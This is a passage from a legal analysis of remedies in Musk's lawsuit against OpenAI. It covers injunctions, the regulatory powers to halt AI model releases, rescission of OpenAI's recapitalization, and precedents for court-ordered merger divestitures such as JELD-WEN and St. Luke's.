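An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) treated the ruling denying Musk an injunction as a defeat for him. Others thought the refusal mattered less than the judge's reasoning. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, told NBC Bay Area (*Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit*, 2025) that the judge saw a possible "serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan but wanted more evidence before granting such an extreme remedy. The Washington Times (2025) reported that lawyers for both sides said they were pleased.

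Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, also took the ruling as a warning to OpenAI, but mistakenly argued that the judge would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing. The judge accepted his standing for the motion, but he had not proved that his gifts created a trust. An attorney general who sued over the same gifts would easily have had standing, but would still have needed to prove the trust.

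Two months after the judge's warning, OpenAI dropped the plan that Musk had tried to block. The warning may have had some effect, but the attorneys general were also pressing OpenAI at the time, so it is hard to say how much.

The ruling left OpenAI free to close the restructuring once the attorneys general were satisfied, and Musk did not ask for another injunction. He might have done better to ask for less, such as an order requiring OpenAI to give the court 30 days' notice before closing. That would have been a small burden on OpenAI and given him a second chance to argue for an injunction, with better evidence and a definite transaction to challenge.

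### How fast a Delaware court can move

In July 2022 Musk tried to back out of an agreement to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. Twitter sued him in the Court of Chancery on 12 July to make him complete the purchase, and a week later Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the court, granted an expedited trial (Reorg, 2022). Twitter had asked for a trial in September and Musk for one early the next year. "Delay threatens irreparable harm," McCormick said (Fortune, *Twitter wins its bid for an expedited trial*, 2022). Law & Crime reported that she told Musk's side they underestimated how quickly the court could work.

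McCormick later set the trial to start on 17 October, according to *Twitter's 5-day trial against Elon Musk to start Oct. 17 in Delaware* (Feeley, 2022). That was 97 days after Twitter sued, compared with almost 21 months in *Musk v. Altman*. The Twitter trial never happened, because Musk agreed in early October to go ahead with the purchase, McCormick paused the case, and the deal closed on 27 October.

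A dispute over a developer's purpose would probably take longer than Twitter's suit against Musk. Twitter had a signed contract at $54.20 a share, and the main question was whether Musk had a valid excuse for not paying. A court deciding whether a charity has abandoned its mission may have to examine years of emails and hear experts on what the business is worth.

Even Twitter's 97-day schedule would have been too slow to stop OpenAI's recapitalization, which closed within weeks of the company disclosing the revised plan in September 2025. If Delaware's attorney general had sued that month, a trial on the same schedule would have begun in December or early January. To keep the deal from closing first, she would have needed an injunction or a promise from OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI needed her approval, which gave her more control over the timing than most plaintiffs get from a judge.

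### Waiting periods before a merger

Federal law usually delays large mergers without a plaintiff having to ask. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a deal worth more than roughly $130 million must usually notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before closing. If either agency demands more information, the companies must generally wait until 30 days after both have supplied it, and collecting the documents often takes months.

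The agencies cannot block a merger just by objecting to it. Once the waiting period ends, they need a court injunction to stop the deal, though they seek it on better terms than a private plaintiff would. The FTC does not have to prove irreparable harm in the usual way, and the statute that lets it sue also allows the court to grant the injunction "without bond".

Some changes of corporate form also fall under the Act. For example, an investor who exchanges a profit interest for voting shares may have to file if the shares are valuable enough. Other deals are designed so that nobody acquires the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid to license its models, and the FTC reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal this way to avoid a filing.

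The review also covers only competition. If a developer with a strict safety charter sold itself to a company with none, the agencies would have no grounds under this law to object unless the sale also reduced competition.

An agency or a court can also let a merger close but order the buyer to hold the businesses separate. The acquired company keeps its own managers and confidential information until the case ends, so a judge can still separate the two. California won an order like this in 1988, after American Stores had bought Lucky Stores, a rival supermarket chain. With two AI developers, the order would have to be in force at closing, because supermarkets take months to combine but a buyer could copy the acquired company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) within hours.

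Judges sometimes refuse to freeze a merger and later order it reversed, as in the St. Luke's case in Idaho, but a plaintiff should not count on a reversal.

### Who can stop a model release

A model release is harder for private plaintiffs to stop than a merger, because it needs no outside approval and outsiders may not hear of it until the model is available. Some governments can act faster than private plaintiffs.

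| Measure | Power over a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | Law; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | None; the state can fine developers | Law; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None; the state can fine developers | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
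| US export controls | The Commerce Department can bar foreign nationals from using a model | Existing law; used this way in June 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before release | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block dangerous models | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or halt a model in an emergency | Discussion draft |

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest existing legal power to recall a model. The Commission can "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does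 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

Requests under Article 93 are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $1.1 billion for the developer in the earlier example, which has revenue of $3 billion a month. The AI Office intends to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". The formal powers are available when those dialogues are not enough. No recall under Article 93 is known as of December 2026, and one would cover only the European market.

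California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not let anyone halt a release. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Potential plaintiffs can therefore learn of the change, but the act gives nobody the power to block it.

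The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Both states' laws now fit what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

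The US government made the fastest intervention so far, without going to court. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The order came three days after the release, while Musk had waited more than three months for a ruling on his injunction.

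Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but the president's own executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement, as had an earlier draft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that without a settled process the government would improvise in an emergency and overreach. The framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

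This speed is little use to a private plaintiff, because the government chooses when to act and an outsider who thinks a model is dangerous has no obvious way to make the government act. Blocking a model also leaves the developer's owners, directors and charter unchanged.

The White House has also obtained promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor may find a reason to stop a release, but someone else would need the authority to stop it.

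*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would supply that authority. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers use them, even internally, and would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

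None of the three is law, and recent bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator John Kennedy's planned AI "kill switch" bill had no date for a vote either. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

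## Reversing a corporate restructuring

Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's conversion through rescission, which cancels a transaction and returns each side to its earlier position. The leading recent ruling on rescission is the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). Musk was a defendant in that case and won because the court could not give him back six years of work. He made his request in the OpenAI case less than four months later.

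### How rescission works

The plaintiff first needs a ground for cancelling the deal. Fraud is the classic ground in contract law, and a breach of fiduciary duty can also be enough in company law. The plaintiff must also show that only cancellation would give full relief, for example because unique property changed hands.

Each side then returns what it received. If a charity exchanged a patent for shares, the buyer returns the patent and the charity returns the shares. The plaintiff must prove that the court can put everyone, including the defendant who broke the law, substantially back in their old position. Judges consider how long ago the deal closed, how complex it was, how many of the shares the public holds and whether cancelling the deal would be unfair to the defendant. Delaware judges have refused to cancel a property deal after more than four years and another transaction after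 nearly five.

The court also has to protect outsiders. Under Delaware's commercial code, someone who buys shares without notice of a rival claim can normally keep them. California's section 5142 similarly protects a charity's business partners.

Even then, a judge can refuse to rescind the restructuring. The Delaware Supreme Court called rescission "an extreme remedy" that courts should grant only when it is "clearly warranted".

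### Void and voidable acts

Delaware law distinguishes between void and voidable corporate acts. An act is void if the corporation had no power to do it, or did it in a way that the law or the corporation's charter forbids. An act is voidable if the corporation had the power but its directors misused it, for instance to enrich themselves. Void shares are invalid from the day the company issues them, whereas voidable shares are valid until a judge cancels them.

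Stockholders can often cure a voidable act by approving it afterwards with full information, and a judge can decline to cancel it if the plaintiff waited too long to sue. Traditionally, nothing could cure a void act, so a mistake in the paperwork could invalidate shares years later. Delaware relaxed this rule in 2014. Under sections 204 and 205 of its corporation law, a board can ratify an act that is void only because the company failed to authorise it properly, or the Court of Chancery can validate it.

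The Court of Chancery limited this cure in *Nguyen v. View* (2017). View had issued shares after its majority stockholder withdrew his consent. It then raised more money, for a total of roughly $500 million, before an arbitrator ruled that the first share issue was invalid. View tried to ratify that issue under section 204. The court refused to dismiss the stockholder's challenge because the statute exists to correct mistakes, and he had deliberately withheld his consent.

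If Musk had proved his claim that OpenAI's leaders betrayed a charity, the recapitalization would probably have been voidable rather than void, so his delay and the attorneys general's approval both counted against him. A future plaintiff might find an act that was void. For example, if OpenAI Group's charter requires the OpenAI Foundation to approve new voting stock and the Group issued stock without that approval, the stock would be void, and *View* suggests that the Group could not ratify it after the Foundation had refused approval. If the Foundation's directors approved the stock for selfish reasons, it would only be voidable.

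### Tesla's cancelled pay award

*Tornetta v. Musk* concerned a package of stock options that Tesla's board gave Musk in 2018. The package had 12 parts, each an option to buy shares equal to 1 percent of the company's total at the time. Musk earned a part whenever Tesla met one target for its market value, from $100 billion to $650 billion, and another for its revenue or profit. Stockholders other than Musk and his brother approved the package with 73 percent of the votes cast. Richard Tornetta, a small stockholder, sued less than three months later.

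Chancellor McCormick held a five-day trial in November 2022. In January 2024 she ruled that Musk had controlled the negotiations, that the directors had failed to prove the pay package was fair, and that the stockholders had voted on misleading information. She cancelled the entire package, which was worth $55.8 billion according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025).

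The package seemed unusually easy to reverse. Musk had not exercised any of the options, so no outsider owned shares from them. McCormick thought the rise in the value of Musk's existing Tesla shares had rewarded him well enough. Tesla's stockholders voted for the package again in June 2024, but she refused to let a vote held after the trial change the result.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the remedy on 19 December 2025 and restored the package, by then worth over $100 billion according to Simpson Thacher (2025). Musk had met every target, and cancelling the options would have left him unpaid for six years of work under that agreement. The court held that gains on shares he already owned could not count as payment for that work. It also held that McCormick should not have expected the defendants to propose a smaller package, because Tornetta had to prove that he was entitled to a remedy.

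The court awarded Tornetta $1 in nominal damages, which recognise a wrong without compensating for it, and cut his lawyers' fees from $345 million to about $54.5 million. The justices had "varying views" on whether the directors had broken the law, and they decided neither that question nor whether the second vote was valid.

Tornetta had not delayed. Musk met the targets while the case was under way, and all the options had vested by January 2023, two months after the trial. A plaintiff can therefore sue promptly and still lose rescission because the defendant keeps performing the contract during the lawsuit. This gives defendants a reason to prolong the case.

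The ruling may matter less for investors than for employees, because a court can return an investor's money with interest but cannot return an engineer's year of work. Musk's argument would therefore be weaker coming from Microsoft than from an OpenAI employee who worked for shares. The decision does not bind a federal judge applying California charity law, although the principle that both sides must return what they received is much older than the Tesla case.

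Tornetta made the outcome worse by seeking too few alternative remedies. He suggested cancelling only the first three parts of the package but dropped the idea, and he never asked for rescissory damages or disgorgement. The court quoted an earlier Delaware judge's warning that "Equity is not a license to make stuff up." A judge needs evidence for a smaller remedy as well as the main one.

### Paying the value of a reversal

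Rescissory damages are money meant to equal what rescission, or cancelling the deal, would have achieved. A court can award them only if rescission would be justified but not feasible. Unlike ordinary damages, they can include the increase in the property's value since the deal.

If a judge found that the OpenAI Foundation should have received 40 percent of the Group in the recapitalization instead of 26 percent, damages would be based on the value of the missing 14 percent. Ordinary damages would start from $70 billion, the value of that stake at closing, when the Group was worth about $500 billion. Rescissory damages would start from about $119 billion, the value of the same stake at OpenAI's later valuation of $852 billion, ignoring the effect of new shares.

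This money would be difficult to collect. OpenAI's directors do not have $119 billion, and if the Group paid, much of the cost would fall on innocent investors. The Court of Chancery has been "extremely reluctant" to award rescissory damages, often because plaintiffs lacked the evidence, and it has said that directors who were merely careless should never have to pay them. Musk would have had the same problem with evidence, because he had no figures for what Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's employees had gained.

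### Nonprofits that had already converted

American health insurers provide the closest precedents. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. State regulators did not at first require it to give anything to charity. After pressure from consumer groups and legislators, Blue Cross agreed in a 1996 settlement to put about $3 billion in cash and stock into two new charities, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

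Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri did something similar in 1994 with its subsidiary RightCHOICE. The state's insurance department approved the reorganisation, but a judge ruled two years later that the nonprofit had exceeded its legal powers. The dispute ended in a settlement, and in 2000 a new charity, the Missouri Foundation for Health, received about 80 percent of RightCHOICE's shares. WellPoint bought RightCHOICE in 2002 for about $1.3 billion, so the charity's stake was worth roughly $1 billion.

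Neither business became a nonprofit again. The public shareholders kept their shares, and the charities received the stake the old nonprofits had held. The Missouri case is particularly useful to a plaintiff challenging OpenAI because a court found the reorganisation unlawful even though an official had approved it.

These settlements were simpler than any remedy a court could impose on OpenAI. Outsiders owned only about a fifth of each subsidiary, so it was fairly obvious how much belonged to charity. At OpenAI, investors and employees had large claims on the profits even before the recapitalization. OpenAI can also argue that the Foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion at closing, was already such a settlement, and a much larger one.

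### Unwinding OpenAI's recapitalization

Suppose a court ruled in December 2026 that the recapitalization was unlawful and tried to restore all parties to the positions they held on 27 October 2025, the day before the recapitalization closed.

| Party | Would hand back | Would get back | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its 26 percent stake and its warrant for more shares | The right to all profits above the caps | It might receive nothing for years |
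| Microsoft | Its stake of roughly 27 percent and its rights to AGI models | Its capped share of profits and its earlier cloud rights | OpenAI has since made deals with other cloud providers |
| Employees and earlier investors | Their ordinary shares | Capped claims on profits | Some may have sold their shares |
| Investors in later funding rounds | Their new shares | Their money | OpenAI may have spent it |
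| Buyers of employees' shares | The shares they bought | The price they paid | The sellers may have spent it or paid tax on it |

The later funding rounds would probably be the hardest part of the restructuring to reverse. OpenAI raises money to pay for computing, and a court cannot recover computing power that the company has already used. In a much smaller Delaware case, *Ravenswood v. Winmill* (2018), the Court of Chancery found that directors had breached their duties over some stock options but refused rescission because the company could not afford to repay what the defendants had paid for them. A court could let OpenAI's later investors keep their shares, but that would not restore the old structure, which capped investors' returns.

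Employee share sales create long chains of claims. If an engineer sold $5 million of shares to a fund, which later sold half of them to another fund, the court would have to trace each sale or let the buyers keep their shares. The engineer's tax bill would also need correcting.

The computing contracts would complicate any reversal of the recapitalization. As part of the deal, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. Six days after the closing, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Amazon was not part of the recapitalization, so it would have a strong claim to keep that contract. But if the court restored Microsoft's earlier right, OpenAI might owe Microsoft compensation for signing the Amazon contract.

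Cancelling the recapitalization could also revive old threats to OpenAI's funding. Some investors had the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by certain deadlines, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. If the court treated the restructuring as if it had never happened, those investors could argue that OpenAI had missed the deadlines. A judge would need to suspend those rights or risk bankrupting the charity's main asset.

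Musk wanted OpenAI to become a pure charity again, but even a complete reversal of the restructuring would not have achieved that. It would have returned OpenAI to its position on 27 October 2025, when it already had a for-profit business with billions of dollars from Microsoft. To make it a pure charity, the court would have had to undo the 2019 transfer and every investment since. Musk cited three cases as precedents for unwinding, but all three concerned mergers, where the court can separate two businesses without returning everyone's payments.

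Returning the property to the nonprofit would also leave that property with a board most of whose members also run the for-profit. Musk wanted the recovered gains to go to "the OpenAI charity", but he had not explained how this would work by closing arguments, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The recapitalization is recent enough to cancel under the usual tests, but it is far too complex to cancel. OpenAI's planned 2027 stock market listing would make cancellation even harder.

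### What the investors knew

OpenAI argued in April 2026 that unwinding the deal "would unsettle the expectations of numerous parties and counterparties" who had relied on it. The counterargument is that these parties knew about the dispute when they invested. Musk had sued over a year before the closing, and in March 2025 the judge called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. The day after the closing, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

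In a January 2026 letter, OpenAI warned its investors and banks that Musk would probably make exaggerated claims as the trial approached, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI warns investors Elon Musk may make outlandish claims*. OpenAI said it could lose no more than $38 million, the amount Musk had donated, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Letter to banks and investors* (2026). The letter shows that investors knew about the lawsuit, but not that they expected to lose their shares. Musk did not formally ask the court to unwind the completed deal until April.

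An investor can also know that someone has sued without knowing that the claim is true. If a lawsuit alone were enough to remove an investor's protection, any plaintiff could deter a company's funders without obtaining an injunction or posting a bond. OpenAI's investors could also cite the attorneys general's approval as a reason to think the deal was lawful.

OpenAI's argument is therefore fairly strong for new investors and for employees who had no part in designing the deal. It is much weaker for Microsoft, which negotiated the recapitalization while it was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. If investors' expectations always prevailed, a company could defeat any challenge by closing the deal quickly and raising more money. A court could instead treat Microsoft and the Group differently from later buyers.

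### Reversing part of the deal

A partial reversal would avoid many of these problems. The Delaware Supreme Court said McCormick could have ordered "a different remedy or more limited form of rescission" in the Tesla case, provided the plaintiff proved a basis for it.

Restoring the Foundation's voting control would achieve little, because the Foundation can already appoint and remove the Group's directors. The directors' legal duty changed more. The for-profit used to put the mission ahead of profit in everything it did, whereas the Group's directors now have to do so only on safety and security. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* points out that the power to fire directors does not change their duties while they are in office. It also notes that no Delaware public benefit corporation has been held liable for failing to pursue its mission.

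A court could order the Group to amend its charter so that the mission comes first in every decision. Nobody would have to return shares or money. The company would be worth less to investors because it could put its mission ahead of profit, but they had accepted this condition before the recapitalization.

The court could also increase the Foundation's stake in the Group. To raise it from 26 to 40 percent, the Group would have to issue the Foundation new shares equal to about 23 percent of the existing total. The other owners' combined stake would fall from 74 to 60 percent, reducing each owner's stake by about 19 percent. This resembles the Missouri settlement, except that later investors would bear part of the cost. Microsoft and other participants in the original deal could instead transfer existing shares to the Foundation, which would leave the later investors' stakes unchanged.

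Bringing back the profit caps would be harder. A judge might apply them only to people who received shares in the recapitalization and exempt later buyers. But the original owners could then escape the caps by selling their shares, unless the judge stopped them from selling or made them pay part of the sale price to the Foundation.

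## Unwinding a completed merger

Musk cited three merger cases as precedents for unwinding OpenAI's conversion, but all three were about divestiture, which is less demanding than rescission because the sellers keep their money and the business can go to a new owner. Two of the cases ended in completed separations, one of a door factory and the other of a doctors' practice, and both took years.

### The power to order a separation

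Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law from 1914, forbids a company from buying another company's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The plaintiff only has to show that this effect is probable, so a merger can be unlawful before anybody has paid a higher price.

Courts often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage market share. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. In the door case, companies with 38 and 16 percent of the market merged, which added about 1,200 points. Federal guidelines at the time presumed harm from an increase of more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market. If an AI developer with 20 percent of such a market bought one with 10 percent, the index would rise by 400.

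The government can challenge an old purchase. In 1949 it sued the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares that du Pont had bought three decades earlier. A trial judge let du Pont keep the shares but took away most of their voting rights. In 1961 the Supreme Court ordered du Pont to sell the whole stake, about 23 percent of General Motors. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI would be just as easy to separate, because selling shares doesn't require dividing a business. It would be harder to prove that the stake harms competition.

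States and private parties got the same remedy, divestiture, in *California v. American Stores* (1990). The FTC had allowed a supermarket merger on condition that American Stores sold some stores, but California thought the condition too weak, sued, and won an order to hold the businesses separate. Section 16 of the Clayton Act lets a person threatened with loss from an antitrust violation seek an injunction, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that this includes divestiture. American Stores then settled and agreed to sell more than 150 supermarkets. The FTC's approval had not protected the deal, which is encouraging for anyone challenging a merger that regulators have allowed.

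Divestiture is still harder for private plaintiffs to win than for the government. Once the government proves a violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour. A private plaintiff that proves a violation must also meet a test much like the one for a preliminary injunction, including a threat of irreparable harm. The defendant can also raise unclean hands or laches (unreasonable delay that harmed the defendant). Earlier private suits had failed because of delay, because damages were available or because a sale would have hurt the defendant more than it helped the plaintiff, according to K&L Gates' *The 4th Circuit Affirms Groundbreaking Divestiture Order in Private Clayton Act Suit* (2021).

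The plaintiff's loss must also come from reduced competition, as when a customer faces higher prices. A donor or former employee therefore does not qualify by objecting that the merged company has dropped its safety commitments.

### How a court carries it out

The judge first decides what to separate. It has to be a business that can survive by itself, so the order may have to include patents, equipment and staff as well as the main asset. The Justice Department asks five questions about a proposed divestiture, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Steves and Sons, Inc. v. Jeld-Wen, Inc* (2021) lists:

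- Are the assets enough to replace the lost competition?
- Does the buyer have a reason to compete?
- Does the buyer have the skill, experience and money to compete?
- Would the sale itself harm competition?
- Do the terms of the sale let the buyer become a viable competitor?

None of these questions is about safety. A judge who wanted a divested AI developer to keep its safety framework would have to write that into the terms of the sale. The door case is a precedent for attaching duties to a sale, because the court made the plant's buyer take over a supply contract with the plaintiff. But a court enforcing the Clayton Act would need a reason connected to competition to impose a safety requirement.

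Among potential buyers of an AI developer, the other large developers have the most money and experience, but selling to one of them could reduce competition again.

Courts often order the divestiture first, let the defendant appeal, and look for a buyer only after the appeal. Few companies want to bid for a business that an appeals court may hand back to its owner. The business meanwhile stays with the defendant, who has little reason to invest in it.

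The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Order to Maintain Assets and Appointing a Monitor and a Divestiture Trustee* (2015) shows how a judge can unwind a completed merger. St. Luke's, a hospital group, had to separate from Saltzer, a doctors' practice. A monitor oversaw the practice, while a trustee, an investment banker, had the exclusive power to sell it, subject to approval by the government and the court. St. Luke's had to pay them both, keep funding the practice and accept a sale "at no minimum price". It could not encourage Saltzer's doctors to join it. The trustee had 12 months to find a buyer or investor, and if he found none, he was to consider making Saltzer a separate company.

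For an AI developer, a similar order would have to guarantee computing power as well as money, and stop the parent from moving the best researchers to its own projects.

### JELD-WEN's door factory

JELD-WEN makes doors and doorskins, the moulded panels on the front and back of most American interior doors. In October 2012 it bought CMI, one of the two other American doorskin makers, including CMI's plant in Towanda, Pennsylvania. The Justice Department had closed its investigation of the purchase the month before.

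Steves and Sons, a family company that makes doors, bought most of its doorskins from JELD-WEN under a long-term contract. After the merger, JELD-WEN raised its prices although its costs were falling, and in 2014 it gave notice that it would end the contract in September 2021. The only other supplier, Masonite, had announced that it would stop selling to independent door makers. Steves asked the Justice Department to investigate the merger again. The department closed its second investigation without acting, and Steves sued in June 2016.

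In 2018 a jury found the merger unlawful. Steves received $36.4 million, three times its past losses under the antitrust claim. That October the judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell Towanda, the first time a US court had ordered divestiture in a private merger suit.

JELD-WEN argued on appeal that the judge should have chosen a milder remedy, such as an order to supply Steves at fair prices. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit disagreed in February 2021, because a supply order would eventually expire and would not help other door makers. It also rejected the laches defence. Steves sued almost four years after the merger, but until 2014 its contract had protected it from the threat that justified a sale. That reasoning would help a plaintiff suing a developer that merged years ago but only recently gave up a promise that had protected the plaintiff.

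The court thought Towanda would probably attract a capable buyer. It did, but the sale took almost four more years, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Steves and Sons, Inc. v. JELD-WEN, Inc* (2024) recounts. A special master, a person the judge appoints to run part of a case, held three rounds of bidding:

1. In the first round, which began in 2021, the special master recommended a bidder, who withdrew after Steves objected.
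2. The second round began in November 2022 and brought 13 bids. Shortly after it started, Steves announced that it was building its own doorskin plant. A company called Woodgrain became the preferred buyer but withdrew in August 2023, worried that Steves would buy less from Towanda.
3. In the third round, in 2024, nine companies made final bids. While the special master was negotiating with the last two, JELD-WEN asked the judge to cancel the divestiture. One bidder left, partly because of that request, and Woodgrain remained.

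Steves paid for its new plant with damages it had won from JELD-WEN. The damages therefore made the divestiture harder to carry out, because Towanda was worth less to a buyer once Steves, its largest customer, could make some of its own doorskins. A plaintiff who seeks both remedies is likely to face the same problem.

JELD-WEN argued that the new plant had made the sale unnecessary. On 19 December 2024, the judge refused to cancel the sale, because Steves would still need to buy doorskins from others and would have none to sell to other door makers. He also rejected the complaint that Woodgrain was paying too little. A forced sale does not have to bring the price a willing seller would get, and Woodgrain was paying 62.5 percent more for the plant than the value JELD-WEN had put on it when it bought CMI.

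The sale closed on 17 January 2025 for $115 million (JELD-WEN, 2025). JELD-WEN appealed again but later gave up. *Jeld-Wen, Steves Close The Door On 10-Year Merger Fight* (Dreid, 2026) reported the end of the case in April 2026.

The sale came eight and a half years after the lawsuit began and more than 12 years after the merger. A doorskin plant is still useful after that long, but OpenAI has not existed for 12 years, and no model from its early years would be worth buying today.

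### St. Luke's and the doctors

St. Luke's took over Saltzer, in Nampa, Idaho, on 31 December 2012. Two competing hospital operators had sued the month before and asked for a preliminary injunction. The judge refused for three reasons, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *St. Alphonsus Med. Ctr. v. St. Luke's Health Sys* (2015). The deal did not require Saltzer's doctors to refer patients to St. Luke's, so the competitors faced little immediate harm. St. Luke's and Saltzer would combine gradually. Their contract also set out how to unwind the deal if a court found it illegal.

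The FTC and the state of Idaho sued in March 2013. After a 19-day trial, the judge ruled in January 2014 that the merger was unlawful and ordered St. Luke's to divest Saltzer. He believed the merger would improve patient care but would probably also raise prices.

On appeal, St. Luke's argued that Saltzer could no longer survive alone. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit pointed out that St. Luke's had told the judge the opposite when trying to avoid the injunction. Saltzer had also received $9 million for goodwill, which would reduce any financial hardship.

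A plaintiff who cannot stop an AI merger should try to get the companies to tell the judge, on the record, that they can easily be separated later. If they do, the plaintiff can ask for an order requiring them to keep that true, for instance by maintaining separate code and computing accounts.

Even with an agreed exit, the separation was slow. The Ninth Circuit refused the FTC's request to speed it up, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FTC fails to speed up St. Luke’s divestiture of Saltzer*. The trustee missed his 12-month deadline, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho (2016) gave him until May 2017. Under the FTC's *Government Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion to Approve the Divestiture* (2017), the deal was to close at about that time, more than three years after the ruling. Change Healthcare, a healthcare management company, took over running the practice.

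The court restored Saltzer as an independent competitor, and it did well at first. It had 40 doctors in 2018 and hoped to have 100, according to the Idaho Business Review's *Saltzer plans its future* (2018). But it did not survive in the market. Healthcare Dive reported that it later sold or leased out its clinics and that its name disappeared.

### Microsoft and Meta

Both separations undid recent mergers that courts had found unlawful. Plaintiffs have done much worse when trying to break up a company that had grown for years or undo acquisitions that regulators had let pass long before.

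In 2001, an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft into one company for Windows and another for its other software. It did so because the trial judge had not held a hearing on the remedy or properly explained his choice, and because it had rejected part of the case on liability. It told the lower court to consider whether Microsoft's unlawful conduct had actually caused its dominance, and said that if the link was weak, an order to stop the conduct would be more suitable than a break-up. The court also doubted that old merger cases were a good guide, since Microsoft had not been formed from separate companies and had no obvious dividing line. The Justice Department dropped its request for a break-up that September.

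In 2025 the judge in the Google search case still relied on the demand for a causal link when he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. An AI developer that broke one rule but owed most of its success to good products could make the same argument. A plaintiff challenging a merger under section 7 has an easier task, because the merger is itself the violation and separating the two companies directly reverses it.

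Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. The FTC let both deals close, but in December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that Meta had bought its rivals to protect a monopoly in social networking.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He required the FTC to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and he found that TikTok and YouTube now competed with it. He did not have to decide whether Meta could still separate Instagram from the rest of its business. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

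That ruling shows the serious risk of challenging an AI merger late. Leadership in AI changes faster than in social networking, so a developer that looked dominant when it bought a rival may have several strong competitors by the time of trial. But the FTC had accused Meta of monopolisation, which is harder to prove than an unlawful merger. A plaintiff who sues under section 7 soon after closing would not need to show that the buyer has a monopoly.

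### Meta's purchase of Manus

In the clearest reversal of an AI acquisition so far, the Chinese government undid Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus. Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the web, write reports and carry out other tasks. Butterfly Effect was founded in China but closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

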